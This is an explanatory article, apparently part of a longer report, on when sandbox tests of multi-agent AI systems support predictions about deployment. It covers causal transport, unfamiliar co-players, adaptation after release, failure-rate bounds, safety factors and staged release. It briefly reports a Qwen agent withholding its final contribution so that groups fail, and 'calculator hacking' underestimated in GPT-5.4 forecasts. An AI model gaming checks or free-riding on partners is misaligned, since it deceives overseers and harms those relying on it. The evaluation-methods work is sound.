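In the real market, the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the mixed markets, an agent's results depended on its trading partners. Opus agents sold for an average of $24.18 to Haiku buyers and $18.63 to other Opus agents. A test with only Opus agents could not have revealed this difference, even with the same people and goods.

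Market D resembled a sandbox test of market A, the real market, in having the same participants, instructions and model, but the two ran at the same time. Anthropic does not compare them directly, and a comparison would mainly measure chance, because the agents traded under the same conditions in both. Participants exchanged the physical goods only after trading had ended. The exchange revealed that one employee had bought a snowboard identical to the one they already owned, which a list of agreed deals could not have shown.

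## Under what conditions can a sandbox test of interacting agents support a prediction?

A sandbox test can support a prediction if the result doesn't depend on the differences between the sandbox and the place where the agents will work, or if testers can measure those differences and correct for them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a method for deciding when such a correction is possible. They call the transfer of a result from one setting to another "transport".

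In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment on each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well at a given age in both cities, they can reweight the results:

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles at that age × share of New Yorkers of that age)

The same calculation works for robots. Suppose robots in a simulated warehouse have a near miss on 1 per cent of trips when the floor is quiet and 6 per cent when it is busy. In the sandbox, 80 per cent of trips take place on a quiet floor, so the overall rate is 2 per cent. In the real warehouse, only 30 per cent of trips take place on a quiet floor, so the corrected prediction is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6, or 4.5 per cent.

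This correction relies on an assumption that a diagram can show. Each arrow means "affects", and "setting" means either the sandbox or the warehouse.

- setting → traffic → near misses
- software → near misses

Here the setting affects near misses only through traffic, so correcting for traffic is enough. But if forklift drivers in the real warehouse brake later than the simulated ones, the diagram needs another line:

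- setting → drivers' reactions → near misses

The rates of 1 and 6 per cent may then be wrong for the real warehouse, and better traffic data won't fix them. The engineers have to measure the drivers' reactions or test the robots with real drivers.

Researchers can't tell from data alone where the arrows belong. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and that these skills differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if the skills differ only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, but it needs correcting if they differ because New Yorkers are older. Both explanations can fit the same data, so the researchers have to know how the difference arose. If the setting might affect every variable in the diagram, no experimental result transfers.

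*From More to Better* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that test new products on simulated customers, and recommends that they state the assumptions linking simulated responses to real ones. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), formal transport gives stronger results than general arguments about benchmarks, but for narrower claims. It suits questions such as "will controller B cause fewer near misses than controller A in this warehouse?" better than questions such as "are these agents cooperative?"

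Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. In their hypothetical example, a robot arm passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with something real. The simulation may have made the gripper too ideal or the clock too regular, or the tests may have left out an object that triggers hidden behaviour. Better evidence about the gripper would not make up for missing evidence about the clock.

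### Unfamiliar co-players

Developers often test an agent with copies of itself, a practice called self-play. After release, the agent may interact with people or with agents built by other companies.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why unfamiliar agents matter more in cooperation than in competition. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the best possible opponent can only gain from an opponent's mistake. In the paper's example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner aims for 8 points but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

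One experiment used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver the soup. Some agents had trained only with themselves or with similar agents. Others had trained with a program that imitated people. The researchers had recordings of 12 to 17 human games per kitchen. They used some to build this program and the rest to build a second imitation for testing. The agents trained without human data did very well with their own copies but much worse with the second imitation.

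With 60 real people, the agent trained on human data did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned an agent's habits and worked around them, which the simulated partner couldn't do. A test with a simulated partner can therefore underestimate how well an agent works with people.

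The failures came from behaviours that worked only when an agent was paired with a copy of itself. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, they moved as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test of how agents perform with unfamiliar partners. Agents train together in a game and then play the same game with strangers that the testers trained separately. The first version had 21 games and about 85 such tests. In two of the games, some agents trained to maximise the group's total reward scored about as well in self-play as agents trained to maximise their own. With strangers,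 the group-reward agents scored closer to an agent acting at random, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them. Self-play scores would not have revealed this weakness. Training agents to be selfish would not have solved the problem in general, because in a game about keeping a river clean, only agents trained for the group's reward did significantly better than random.

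*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents know the game and changes only the social situation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, changed both the partners and the surroundings. In one task, two agents earned a reward if they both stood on the same one of two goals. Agents that had trained in self-play with the goals in many positions coped with new positions, but their scores fell with new partners. When the positions and partners were both new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied pool of partners. Agents trained with varied partners and surroundings also scored highest with 73 human players in two *Overcooked* kitchens. Zhang and colleagues note that the variety of partners and surroundings in training limits how well these agents perform.

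Language-model agents can sometimes cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested them on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In self-play, where every player is the same model, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that mixed the two scored in between. Older agents trained by trial and error had scored far worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. The result is preliminary and covers only one pair of models.

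Copies can also do worse together than different agents might. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model coordinated better when they had to make the same choice than when they had to make different ones. With the same information and reasoning, they tended to pick the same option. A self-play test can therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, how well different agents would coordinate.

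*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how one stranger can make a reliable group fail. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses what they have left with a probability that the players know. The pool reaches exactly 120 if each player contributes an equal share of 2 per round.

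Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups did. The Qwen agent usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool short of the target at 118. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could still reach the target with a Qwen agent because they contributed more than necessary.

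A tester who recorded only success or failure would have rated the Gemini and Grok groups equally reliable, since both always succeeded in self-play. Recording the size of the pool would have shown that the Gemini groups succeeded with no margin. The study covers one game and one model from each of five companies, so it doesn't show how often a single outside agent has this effect in other games or with other models.

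Testers can't try every possible group. Five kinds of agent can form 210 different groups of six, and 20 kinds can form 177,100. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* calls comprehensive testing infeasible beyond small numbers of agents. A practical alternative is to replace one member at a time with an agent from another developer, then vary how many outside agents the group contains.

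### Adaptation after release

People and agents may change their behaviour once a new system is in use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about chatbots, where later messages may depend on the model's answers, the user's choices and the interface design. Past conversations alone therefore can't establish what users will write next.

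Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past economic data may stop holding under a new policy, because people take the policy into account when they make decisions. Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that change the outcomes they predict.

Suppose a navigation service tells drivers each morning how many cars to expect on a bridge. Without a forecast, 900 drivers would use it. With one, some of them avoid it:

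cars on the bridge = 900 − b × forecast

Here b measures how strongly drivers react, and the number of cars can't fall below zero. The service takes its first forecast, 900, from a simulation in which drivers never react. After that, each day's forecast is the previous day's count.

| Day | Forecast and result if b = 0.5 | Forecast and result if b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900, then 450 cars | 900, then 0 cars |
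| 2 | 450, then 675 cars | 0, then 900 cars |
| 3 | 675, then 563 cars | 900, then 0 cars |
| 4 | 563, then 619 cars | 0, then 900 cars |

With the weaker reaction, the number of cars approaches 600, and a forecast of 600 comes true. With the stronger reaction, a forecast of 400 would come true, but daily updates never reach that number. Each update multiplies the error by −b, as in the power rig with two resistors, so the error shrinks only if b is less than 1.

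Testers can forecast a stable outcome if they know how strongly others will react, the reactions are weak enough for behaviour to settle, and there is only one state it can settle into. Predictions are also safer when they cover a period too short for anyone to adapt, or when they depend on physical limits, such as how many cars a bridge can carry. In a sandbox with fixed co-players, nobody else reacts, so running it more often won't show how strong the reactions would really be. To estimate that, testers need people or learning agents who take part for several rounds and see the results.

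Measuring something can also lead people to change it. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Manufacturers then rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, people's levels change, and researchers have to reassess the effect of the original treatment. Similarly, if a marketplace ranks agents by the number of complaints they receive, their owners may find ways to reduce complaints without improving service.

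Some agents adapt less than expected, which can make them easier to predict. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every level of risk above zero. Human groups playing by the same rules had reached the target in half their games at a risk of 90 per cent and in none at 10 per cent. A forecast based on these models' behaviour might hold at a new level of risk, but it would be a poor guide to how people would behave.

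These habits can disappear when developers change the instructions. Contributing is pointless at zero risk, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave an average of 18.0 units under neutral wording. It gave 0.3 when the instructions added that only its own final payoff mattered. Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent with new wording or a new tool as effectively a different agent. A sandbox result therefore applies to one configuration, and developers need to repeat at least part of the test after a change.

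### What a clean record shows

Even a realistic sandbox can miss rare failures. If a group fails in none of n independent runs, testers can still calculate how high the true failure rate might be:

1. If each run fails with probability p, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent. At any higher failure rate, such a clean record would be even less likely.
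3. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n.

If 300 sandbox runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A company whose agents do 10,000 jobs a day could therefore still face about 100 failures a day. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 jobs, it would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

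The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the testers ran the group 30 times in each of ten warehouse layouts, and some layouts make failures more likely. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs in the same layout, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 300/(1 + 29ρ) independent ones, by a standard approximation from survey statistics.

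| ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

When no run has failed, testers can't see whether failures cluster, so they can't tell from the results which row applies. They have to judge this from what the runs had in common, such as a layout, a simulated user or a set of instructions. If ρ is 1, a thousand more runs in the same ten layouts would leave the bound at 26 per cent, while 20 new layouts without a failure would lower it to about 10 per cent.

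A feature shared by every run reduces the number of independent cases only if that feature can differ after release. Using the same version of a language model in every run is not a problem if the company will deploy that version. But if the same program played the customer in every run, the test covers only one kind of customer, no matter how many conversations it included.

For rare dangers, Reid and colleagues recommend adversarial tests and deliberate disturbances rather than many repetitions of normal conditions. Such tests can need far fewer runs. Suppose testers cut the radio link in 300 independent runs and the group never fails. The failure rate during an outage is then probably below 1 per cent. If outages affect one mission in 1,000, they should cause a failure in fewer than one mission in 100,000. Testers would need 300,000 ordinary missions to establish the same limit. This approach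 works only for dangers that testers have thought of, and only if the simulated outage resembles a real one.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to estimate the rate after deployment. If 2 per cent of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the estimate is 10 per cent. They advise using a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a limited environment and a larger one for a complex environment, but they don't say how large.

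Multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a factor is reasonable if the simulation contains the cause of the failure but makes it too rare. A team that has compared earlier forecasts with real results can use the errors to choose the factor, but one factor may not suit every kind of failure. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, a factor of 5 would have covered the roughly 2.5-fold underestimate for false statements, but not the 21-fold underestimate for calculator hacking.

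A safety factor can't help if the simulated rate is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Testers could apply the factor to the upper bound instead. For example, 300 clean runs give an upper bound of about 1 per cent, which a factor of 5 would raise to 5 per cent. This allows for the limited number of runs, but not for causes of failure that the simulation leaves out. In the cluttered household scene in *ManiGuard*, the 90 clean simulated trials give an upper bound of about 3 per cent, but the real rate of rule-breaking was 59 per cent. The factor would have had to be about 18, and nothing in the simulated results indicated that it should be so large.

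Testers can check whether a simulation can produce a particular failure by deliberately introducing its cause. If simulated robots still never collide after testers disable their sensors, the absence of collisions in ordinary runs is very weak evidence that real robots would avoid them.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release tests a prediction on real systems while limiting the harm if it is wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, then to a limited pilot and finally to full deployment with monitoring. Before the pilot, developers can add shadow running, in which the new agents receive live inputs and record what they would do while the old system stays in control.

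| Stage | New evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | How the agents interact under chosen conditions | Whether those conditions match real use |
| Shadow running | Real inputs, real load and the agents' response times | How others would react to the new agents |
| Small pilot | Real reactions and consequences | Larger groups, slow adaptation and rare failures |
| Full deployment with monitoring | Behaviour at full size | Future changes in the agents or their surroundings |

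Shadow running has the same weakness as replaying old conversations, because everyone else still reacts to the old system.

A pilot can also hide problems. Reid and colleagues warn that people often supervise pilots more closely than they will supervise the finished system, and may fix coordination failures before anyone notices them. Testers can record each human intervention and count it as a possible failure. They also have to record enough detail to explain what went wrong. Singh and colleagues point out that testers can't recover a software timing fault from a field trial if nobody logged it.

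Each stage provides stronger evidence if developers write down their predictions beforehand. For a pilot with 20 warehouse robots, they might predict an average wait of 40 to 60 seconds at junctions and failures on fewer than 1 per cent of jobs. If they adjust the simulation after seeing the results, they have to test the adjusted version at the next stage. A result that is better than predicted also needs an explanation, because whatever made the simulation too pessimistic might have the opposite effect in a larger group.

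A stopping rule states in advance which results will end or reverse the release. Suppose the developers will stop if at least 4 of the first 100 jobs fail, and that jobs fail independently. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 2 per cent. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the chance of stopping is about 74 per cent.

Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the developers apply a rule that triggers at four or more failures to each of 20 batches of 100 jobs, a group of agents with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 31 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. Raising the threshold for each batch reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real problems. For failures that spread quickly or can't be undone, waiting for four may be too late, and the rule should respond to a warning sign such as a growing queue.

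### Why a successful small trial can mislead

Some failures appear only above a certain group size. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second, each agent sends two new requests a second, and agents resend any request that fails. The server can handle groups of 10, 20 or 40 agents. With 51 agents, it receives 102 new requests a second, so the backlog grows by two requests every second and reaches 1,200 after ten minutes. The delayed-agreement example had a similar threshold, between 31 and 32 agents.

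More trials with 40 agents would lower the upper bound on failures for groups of that size, but would provide no direct evidence about a group of 51. The load on the server is more informative. It rises from 20 to 40 to 80 per cent across the three trials, so doubling the group again would overload it. Developers who track how close a system is to its limits can often see a threshold approaching before anything fails. They can also run the sandbox with more agents than they plan to deploy. Since a simulation may put the threshold in the wrong place, as the one for the Bordeaux drones did, they should enlarge the real group in small steps as it nears the threshold.

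Huynh and colleagues calculated another effect of size, using the payoffs from their games to work out which model would spread if people tended to copy agents that earned more. In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen3-235B would have the advantage, because the player who contributes least in a group always keeps the most. At a risk of 90 per cent, its spread would lower the share of games that reached the target to 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent if models were chosen at random.

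With just seven or eight agents forming random groups of six, the calculation instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A trial with six agents would therefore have identified the wrong model for a population of eight. The team calculated the effects of copying rather than observing it, and the result changed when copying depended only weakly on earnings or when they removed one of the models.

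A small trial can also involve the wrong mix of co-players. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. In a pilot, its cars would mostly meet human drivers and other companies' cars, but if they became popular, they would mostly meet one another. In one Melting Pot game, agents did well in self-play and with strangers but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent, because some had learned specialised roles that relied on others doing different jobs. Before expanding a pilot, developers should therefore also test groups made up almost entirely of copies of the new agent.

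### Conditions and checks

| Condition | Check | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Testers know which differences between sandbox and deployment affect the result | Draw the diagram, then compare inputs, load and timing during shadow running | The group fails under live conditions that the sandbox never covered |
| The group works with unfamiliar co-players | Replace members one at a time with people or other developers' agents | A group that always succeeded fails after one replacement |
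| Adaptation is weak, or the test includes it | Let co-players see the results and respond over several rounds | The prediction holds at first, then results drift or swing back and forth |
| There are enough independent runs | Count the different layouts, users and other shared causes | Many failures arrive together after a clean test |
| The simulation can produce the failure | Introduce the cause on purpose | No failures in simulation but many in the field |
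| The test covers the planned group size and mix | Test larger groups and groups made up mostly of copies, and track margins | A successful pilot fails soon after it expands |
| The tested agents are the ones released | Record the model, instructions and tools, and retest after changes | Behaviour changes after a small edit to the instructions |
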